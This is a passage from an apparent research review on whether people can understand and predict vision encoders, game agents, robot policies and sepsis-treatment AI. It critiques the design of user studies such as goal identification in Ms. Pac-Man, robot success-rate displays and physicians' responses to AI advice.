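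The four models trained without category labels also learned from different and much larger collections of images, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. The choice of features may have favoured the supervised models too, because the researchers picked features for their importance in classifying images, the task those models were trained on.

The comparison in *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which had no human participants, has a similar problem. It counts the individual dimensions of a code whose sign, positive or negative, helps to tell whether an image belongs to a broad category. A supervised ViT had more such dimensions than DINOv2 for 11 of 12 categories, for example 36 against 6 for insects, and neither had any for food. But the supervised model had been trained to sort images into 1,000 narrower classes, so one would expect its dimensions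 to match categories better.

A better-controlled test would train two encoders of the same design on the same play log, one with labels and one by latent prediction, and then give people the clicking and description tasks for both. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

### From photographs to policies

Robots already use vision models of this kind, and Colin and colleagues cite the robot policy OpenVLA as an example. An engineer who builds a policy on a frozen DINOv2 should therefore expect some of DINOv2's features to be hard to name. It is much less clear what the results imply for an encoder trained on a robot's own log.

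Many such encoders receive joint angles instead of images, so participants have no image to click on. Features that matter for control may also concern change over time, such as a drawer starting to slide, which a still photograph can't show. Others may concern the relation between two places, such as the distance from the gripper to the handle. If focal features are easier to read, people might easily recognise a feature for a lamp that shows the state of the lock but struggle to recognise one for the distance to the handle, even if the policy uses only the distance.

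A readable feature can mislead people if it doesn't affect the policy's actions, as the lock doesn't affect the robot arm's. Colin and colleagues measured whether people understand features, but not whether that understanding helps them predict what a system will do.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Other researchers have tested prediction directly, mostly with agents in games and small simulated worlds. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four rewards: for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people a game situation with an explanation of the agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. In the table, "confident" includes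 "very confident".

| Explanation | Correct (%) | Confident answers (%) | Correct when confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0 | 68 | 57 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9 | 45 | 37 |
| Next action in words | 28.7 | 55 | 28 |
| Heatmap of what influenced the next action | 22.5 | 47 | 24 |

The most helpful explanation, a video of a similar moment, resembles the recorded precedents that some offline controllers provide. But the video also shows how the agent behaves, and no group watched ordinary play for comparison, so the benefit may not come from the moment being similar. The reward forecast helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, the only goal with negative rewards. People shown the heatmaps did no better than guessing, even when they felt confident. The same question about goals could be used to test the reward maps of zero-shot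 methods, which are meant to show what task the system has inferred.

Explanations helped more when people had to find the cause of a failure. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained agents to make coffee in a small grid world and then removed, moved or blocked an object. All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots from it. About half also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly. All participants then chose the cause from 16 combinations of object and change. The group with the pictures was right 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for the others.

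The researchers deliberately trained these agents on a single fixed layout, so the pictures mostly showed the layout before the change. A plain picture of the training layout might have helped as much, but no group received one. For a robot arm pulling at a locked drawer, a similar method could show the drawer unlocked, if the model generating the picture had retained information about whether the drawer was locked.

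In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether written explanations helped people predict an agent's next action. They trained a decision tree to imitate an agent in a simulated rescue mission, and a language model turned the tree's rules for each decision into an explanation. The 29 participants predicted the agent's next move before and after reading. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, and 14 times as high as with explanations that a language model wrote from recorded states and actions. Explanations written from recorded states and actions thus seem to have been worse than none, yet participants did not significantly prefer either kind of explanation.

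They also could not tell which explanations contained invented statements. The agents in this environment followed hand-written rules, so the study shows that text can help people predict simple behaviour but does not show that it can explain a learned policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also reports that its explanations led to more correct predictions than a baseline, in this case for teams of agents.

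A robot's success rate may be more useful than a description of what could go wrong. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed participants videos of robot policies, including OpenVLA, attempting 16 tasks. Before each video, participants said how confident they were that the robot would succeed. They had up to four pieces of information: an estimated success rate for the task, its most likely failure, and the same two facts about a similar task.

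Only the estimated success rate for the task itself significantly improved participants' predictions, to 61.9 per cent correct. Always predicting success would have done slightly better, because the robots succeeded about 66 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy was this low partly because the researchers counted neutral answers as predictions of failure. Most participants called the failure descriptions useful, but the descriptions did not measurably improve their predictions.

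Ratings of this kind are common in the field. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants gave an average rating of 4.00 for how well they could anticipate the agents' next moves. Given the Ms. Pac-Man results, such a rating is poor evidence that they could actually predict those moves. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which people watch demonstrations and then predict what the robot will do in a new environment.

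### Doctors and policies learned from hospital records

No published study appears to have people predict the actions of a policy trained with offline reinforcement learning on a self-supervised encoder. The closest studies instead measure doctors' decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The AI Clinician is an offline policy that learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients to recommend doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It sorts patients into 750 clusters and has no pretrained encoder. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) asked 86 doctors to prescribe for patient cases shown on a computer, with or without the AI Clinician's advice. The advice moved their fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour. Adding a list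 of the measurements that had most influenced the advice had no extra effect (the shift was 85 ml per hour). Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) let 24 clinicians work with a version of the same policy. Both papers studied whether clinicians accepted the advice, not whether they could predict it.

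Doctors may not consult explanations when they most need them. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 physicians in a simulated ward and gave them made-up advice, some of it dangerous. The on-screen explanations included the most influential training examples and the difference in Q-value between the recommended action and the alternatives. Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. Eye-tracking data from half of the physicians showed that they looked more often at unsafe advice than at safe advice, but did not look more often at its explanations.

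The only one of these systems with a self-supervised encoder did not use reinforcement learning. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to restore corrupted patient records. For each new patient, their system compares the encoder's codes to find the 100 most similar recorded cases, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. The system resembles the example-based controllers, but it doesn't learn a treatment's long-term value.

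The researchers gave 228 physicians difficult cases for which a panel of experts had rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose a top-rated treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have achieved 31.8 per cent. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one but better. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the advice prompted them to reconsider the patient. The researchers did not ask physicians what the system would recommend next or why, so the experiment can't show whether they understood the system.
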